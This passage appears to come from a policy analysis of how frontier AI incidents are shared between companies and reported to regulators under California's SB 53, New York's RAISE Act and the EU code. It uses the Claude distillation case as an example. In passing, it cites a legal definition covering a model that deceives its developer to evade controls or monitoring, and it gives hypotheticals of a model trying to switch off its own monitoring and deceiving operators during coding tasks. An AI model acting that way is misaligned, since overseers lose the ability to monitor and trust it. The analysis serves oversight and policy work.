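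BSR offered GIFCT as an example of effective transparency. After civil society groups criticised the hash database, GIFCT consulted them, made a video explaining how the database worked and published detailed reports, which BSR thinks helped win their trust. That verdict is generous, because GIFCT still doesn't publish how many posts its members wrongly removed, much the same figure BSR wanted from Lantern.

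AI companies would face the same problem as Lantern whenever they shared information about suspected users. A biology teacher who asks how a toxin works may look suspicious if another company sees only her email address and the label "possible weapons research". The company that flagged her could attach the whole conversation, which would make a mistake easier to spot but would also send her private questions to several other companies. Jailbreaks do not raise this problem, because a company can share the prompt without saying who wrote it.

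### When the law requires a report

Companies share information continuously and by choice, but they report an incident to a public authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. The main reporting deadlines for frontier AI are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Rules since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
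| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Most urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same as California | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
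| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

In the most urgent cases, California and New York require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it either determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the reasonable-belief trigger, a company could delay its report by taking a long time to decide whether an incident had occurred. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely taken place, but legislators got her to accept the stricter rule.

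The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. This is a weak objection to the New York rule, because a first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can correct the report later.

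The objection applies more to the EU code, which asks for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) explains. But companies that follow the code can send updates as they learn more. They must also watch for incidents in the news, research papers and public databases, and let users and other developers report problems to them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. Companies that haven't signed the code must still report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act, but they have to show another way that they comply.

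The American laws have short deadlines but cover few incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways, and New York uses the same definition:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
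- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Most of the incidents that companies could learn from aren't reportable. The definition of a reportable incident excludes jailbreaks that nobody has used to cause serious harm, dangerous capabilities that testers find before they cause harm, and thefts of a frontier model's weights in which nobody is hurt. It does include deception that harms no one, so legislators evidently saw the value of early warnings in that case.

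The laws cover dangerous capabilities in other ways. Large developers must send both states a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous capability before it causes an incident, though perhaps several months after the testers did.

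A report may also never reach the companies that could use it. California officials can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and New York's can pass them to other government bodies. Neither state's recipients include rival developers, whose models may have the same flaw. The nuclear industry's institute both collects reports from operators and sends warnings to all of them.

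### An incident followed through both routes

Anthropic accused three rival developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy, or distill, its Claude model. Companies later shared information about the distillation, which makes the case a useful test of whether AI incidents can be shared as hashes are.

Under the Forum's agreement, Anthropic could have told the other members how to recognise the accounts. Many might have used the same payment method, for instance, or sent similar prompts at the same hours. OpenAI and Google could then have searched their own records for the same pattern and closed any matching accounts. The public record covers only part of what happened.

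| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI wrote to a committee of Congress, and Google's threat researchers published a report covering distillation | Congress and the public |
| 23 February | Anthropic named the three companies | Everyone |
| By 6 April | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information through the Forum, as Bloomberg reported | At least those three companies |
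| 4 June | Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that copied models did not inherit the originals' safeguards | Congress and the public |

Anthropic may have warned the other companies privately well before its public announcement, or only afterwards. Bloomberg did not name Amazon, Meta or Microsoft among the companies sharing information, although all three had signed the agreement. Developers outside the Forum could read Anthropic's announcement but had no right to the more detailed signs that would help them find similar accounts.

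Officials would have learned even less from the reports the law requires. California's reporting duty was already in force, but Anthropic seems not to have had to report the copying, because the copiers collected Claude's answers, not its weights, and nobody was hurt. New York's law uses the same definition, so the result would probably be the same in 2027.

EU rules might have required a report if the copying counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the law firm BCLP says must be reported within five days. It seems doubtful that the copying counted, because the accounts used the service much as ordinary customers do, even if their owners had lied about who they were. Officials and the public learned about these accounts because Anthropic chose to tell them.

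Anthropic had good reason to disclose the incident, since it was the victim and wanted governments to act against its rivals. A company that had caused an incident through its own carelessness would have much less reason to disclose it. The Claude case therefore probably makes voluntary disclosure look more dependable than it is.

The legal route would matter more if a model's weights were stolen. Suppose a developer discovers such a theft on 1 March 2027. If the breach is serious, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office by 6 March, but California and New York require no report yet because nobody has been hurt. On 20 March the developer learns that somebody has used the stolen model in an attack that injured several people. It must now report to New York by 23 March and to California by 4 April. If the attackers are about to strike again, it must also tell the police or another suitable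 authority by 21 March.

None of these deadlines requires the developer to warn its competitors. The same thieves could have been inside another company's network since 1 March. A quick message through the Forum could protect that company weeks before California's deadline, if the company was a member and the developer was willing to admit the theft.

### Confidential reports and hidden patterns

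The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less information if they fear fines, lawsuits or giving their rivals an advantage. It is especially concerned about near misses, which companies usually don't have to report. If a company's safety team tells the Forum about one, the company's lawyers may worry that the message will later count as proof that the company knew of a reportable incident.

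New York's law makes this worry more realistic. Suppose an engineer writes to the Forum on Monday that a model may have tried to switch off its own monitoring. If the company reports the event to the state ten days later, an investigator could use the message to argue that the 72-hour reporting period began on Monday. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineer not to write. Legislators could reduce this problem by specifying that a message sent to warn other companies does not by itself start the 72-hour period, but a broad exemption would let companies use the Forum to avoid reporting real incidents.

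Meserole similarly asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to government agencies.

California and New York have already accepted much of the case for confidentiality. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center provides a portal through which developers and members of the public can submit reports in confidence. By 1 January 2027, California must publish its first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must publish annual summaries from 2028. Both states' summaries must combine the reports and remove names.

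The argument for confidentiality is weaker when the law requires a report. A company that reports near misses voluntarily can stay silent if it dislikes the terms, but a developer with a reportable incident has to tell the state whether or not the report will become public. New York can fine a large developer up to $3 million for a violation after the first. Publicity could still affect what companies report, because they have to decide whether an incident meets the definition. A developer that expects bad headlines may decide that a model's deception did not "materially" increase the risk.

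Secrecy can also hide patterns across companies. Suppose three developers each have one case in which a model deceives its operators during a long coding task. Each might treat its own case as an unusual mistake. A state official who read all three reports could see a common problem, but researchers and customers could not. The official might also miss it if one company reported only to California and another only to the EU.

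Annual summaries may not fix this, because there are so few frontier developers that even a description without names could identify the company. If officials remove enough detail to prevent that, readers may learn only that a small number of incidents occurred.

Companies have disclosed little on their own. Rishi Bommasani and his colleagues found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly produced incident reports, according to Mountain View Voice. Bommasani, a lead author of the report that strongly influenced SB 53, also said the law's success would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it. An agency with too few experts could miss patterns across the reports it receives.

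California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). A tester who believes her employer is hiding a serious danger can report it to the state attorney general. This makes secrecy riskier for the company, but it depends on an employee who understands what happened and is willing to risk her career despite the legal protection.

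The best evidence for confidentiality would be many useful warnings that companies would never have shared publicly. The Forum may have such evidence, but it hasn't published figures that would let others judge. GIFCT reports how many hashes its members share but doesn't release the videos, and AI bodies could do something similar. They could keep jailbreaks, users' details and descriptions of security gaps confidential, but publish how many incidents of each kind occurred, how many companies they affected and how long the companies took to respond. If so few companies were involved that the figures would identify one, the body could wait a year before publishing.
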